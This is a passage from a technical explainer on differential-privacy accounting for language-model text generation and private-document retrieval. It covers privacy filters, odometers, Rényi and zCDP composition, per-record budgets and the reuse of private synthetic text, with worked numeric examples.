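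The total privacy loss can also reveal private information. If one patient's rare condition makes the prompts disagree, the total is higher when that patient's note is in the batch. An attacker who knows the other notes could calculate the total with and without that note and see which one the hospital published. Flemings and colleagues note that an operator can use smooth sensitivity to add noise to the total before releasing it. They also note that combining data-dependent accounting with subsampling amplification is an open problem, so a system like DP-OPT could not simply apply both.

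Stopping generation when a data-dependent total reaches the budget is also unsafe, because the stopping point then depends on the private records in a way the total doesn't cover. AdaPMixED therefore reports its total but doesn't enforce a budget.

### Stopping at a running total

The stopping problem exists even when each token's ε0 doesn't depend on private data. Suppose an operator uses more prompts whenever a note reaches a difficult passage. Each token's ε0 then depends on the text so far, so nobody knows in advance how many tokens the budget will cover.

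The usual composition theorems require the number of steps and the privacy parameters of each step to be fixed in advance. In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) proved that an analyst can instead apply basic composition to the ε values used so far, because no stopping rule can push the loss above their sum. They also proved that this approach fails for advanced composition.

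The failure occurs because advanced composition allows the loss to exceed its bound with probability δ′ at any single length, and a system that can stop anywhere gives the loss a chance to exceed the bound at every length. In the worst case with ε0 = 0.1 per token, a normal approximation gives a probability of a few times δ′ that the loss exceeds the bound at some length between 100 and 10,000 tokens.

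Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for this setting, a privacy filter and the odometer described earlier. The filter takes a budget in advance and halts the process before the total privacy loss exceeds it. The odometer has no budget and gives a running upper bound on the loss. Their filter had the same growth rate as advanced composition but much larger constants.

With Rényi accounting, filters add no extra privacy loss. Feldman and Zrnic proved this for a Rényi bound at a fixed order in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020), and *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* extended the result to approximate zCDP, which allows each step a small failure probability. The filter adds the next step's ρ to the total so far and stops if the sum would exceed the budget.

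The proof considers the quantity

Z = e^((α−1)(L − αR)),

where L is the privacy loss so far and R is the sum of the ρ values so far. Each new token multiplies Z by a factor that averages at most 1, whatever the earlier tokens were. A gambler cannot profit from a fair or unfavourable game by choosing when to quit, so the average of Z at the stopping point is still at most 1. Since R never exceeds the budget ρ, the average of e^((α−1)L) is at most e^((α−1)αρ), which is the definition of zCDP with parameter ρ. The operator thus gets the same guarantee as if every charge had been set in advance.

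In the running example, ε = 8 allows a total ρ of 1.052 under the sharper conversion. After 500 tokens with 100 prompts, 0.427 remains. If the operator then switches to 200 prompts, ε0 halves, each token adds a quarter as much to ρ, and the remaining budget covers another 1,366 tokens. The operator can decide to switch after reading the text generated so far.

PLD accounting doesn't have this flexibility. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter that combines the PLDs of the steps and stops when the result would exceed the budget. This filter is safe for every budget only if the possible totals are totally ordered, meaning that for any two of them, one leaks at least as much as the other at every ε. Real mechanisms rarely satisfy this condition. One total may leak more at small ε and another at large ε, and an adversary can exploit the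 difference by choosing the next step after seeing the previous outcome. The condition fails even when every step satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. In these cases, ε and δ worsen by at most a factor that grows slowly, as a power of logarithms.

Odometers carry an extra penalty, which *Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021) describes as small. The next table uses one of the odometers from *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, with ε0 = 0.1, a failure probability of 10^-6, and the odometer's free parameter set to work best near a thousand tokens.

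| Tokens (m) | Length fixed in advance | Odometer, valid at every length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 21.6 | 22.9 |
| 10,000 | 102.6 | 107.9 |

The odometer adds only about 6% at a thousand tokens. But both columns use only ε0, and an operator who commits to at most a thousand tokens can use the bounded-range curve and report 8.85. An odometer is mainly useful when nobody can set a limit beforehand.

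### A separate budget for each record

A filter can also track each record individually. In Feldman and Zrnic's version, each record has its own Rényi budget, and the system stops using the record once that budget is used up. Records that have had little influence stay in use for longer. *S-BDT* (2023), a system that trains decision trees privately, uses this filter to run any number of rounds on the records that still have budget left.

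Here a charge can safely depend on private data, unlike in AdaPMixED, because each record's charge depends only on that record and the outputs already released. When a record uses up its privacy budget, the system silently drops it and continues with the others. The individual totals must stay secret because they reveal how each record was used.

This method suits services that answer questions by searching private documents. Zhang's October 2026 survey, *From One Query to Many*, describes MURAG, a system that gives each document a budget for M answers. Each answer has its own budget ε_q, which MURAG deducts from a document's budget whenever the document's relevance to the question passes a fixed threshold. The privacy guarantee is M·ε_q, however many questions users ask.

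The drawback is that popular documents disappear. With M = 1, a document relevant to 1% of questions has an even chance of being retired after about seventy questions, and one relevant to a quarter of them is more likely than not to be retired within three. If a hospital's staff keep asking about the same patients, the service soon loses the notes it needs most. Passing the threshold also uses up a document's privacy budget even if the document isn't among the few the system uses, so a loose threshold wastes budget.

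### What ε means for a stream of answers

Zhang found that the budgets reported for these services cover different things. Of the five systems in the survey, three state a guarantee for a single answer, MURAG caps the total for each document, and one generates a private synthetic collection once and uses it to answer every question. A synthetic collection generated with ε = 10 keeps that guarantee for any number of questions. By basic composition, a system with ε = 10 and δ = 10^-4 per answer has a total of ε = 1,000 and δ = 0.01 after a hundred answers. Even the exact composition formula lowers this ε by less than 0.0001.

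Much of this loss comes from converting to (ε, δ) too early, as in the earlier example of ten notes. For a hundred answers of a hundred tokens each, from the same hundred prompts with ε0 = 0.1, converting each answer separately gives a total ε of 286 at δ = 10^-6, while converting once gives 37.4. Even 37.4 is too large to protect anyone well, although each answer alone has an ε of only about 2.9. According to Zhang, token-level accounting might lower the totals, but none of the papers with per-answer guarantees gives a bound for a stream of answers.

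Retrieval also rules out subsampling amplification. DP-OPT's loss per token fell sharply because each record had a 1.54% chance of being used. A search engine picks documents by relevance, not at random, so a service that reads ten documents out of a million can't claim the same reduction. Random sampling before the search would make amplification possible, but it would usually miss the few documents that the question needs.

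Some of these services reduce m with the sparse vector technique. In one that Zhang describes, groups of retrieved documents vote on each token, and a noisy test checks whether the votes support the token the model would have written without any documents. The service makes a private choice only when they don't, so a long answer with few disagreements adds little privacy loss.

The guarantee also covers only what the accounting includes. If the service displays the documents it used, anyone can see that those documents are in the collection. To satisfy the guarantee, the service must show a private document word for word with probability at most δ, whatever the value of ε, because it could never show that document if it were not in the collection.

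### Reusing text that is already private

Copying or rewriting a differentially private text adds nothing to the total privacy loss, by the post-processing property. The public prompt in Amin and colleagues' system relies on this. Bie and Syed describe that prompt as a drafter that reads the synthetic text so far, so it can continue a pattern established by earlier private tokens without adding to the privacy loss.

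*Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs* (Flemings, Gan et al., 2025) compares two ways to use a privacy budget for question answering. The first reads private examples for every answer, so privacy loss adds up over the number of questions times the maximum answer length. For 1,000 questions with answers of up to 100 tokens, that is 100,000 private token choices. The second generates private answers to a few public questions once, then puts these question-answer pairs in the prompt for all later questions. Four answers of 100 tokens need 400 private token choices, and later questions add no privacy loss.

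By the same reasoning, a hospital can use its privacy budget to generate a few hundred private tokens, then have a public model turn them into thousands of varied notes. The new notes can't contain more about the patients than the private tokens did, so the variety comes from the public model. If a user asks about a treatment that the released text never mentions, the hospital has to go back to the original records, and any answer from them uses more of the budget.
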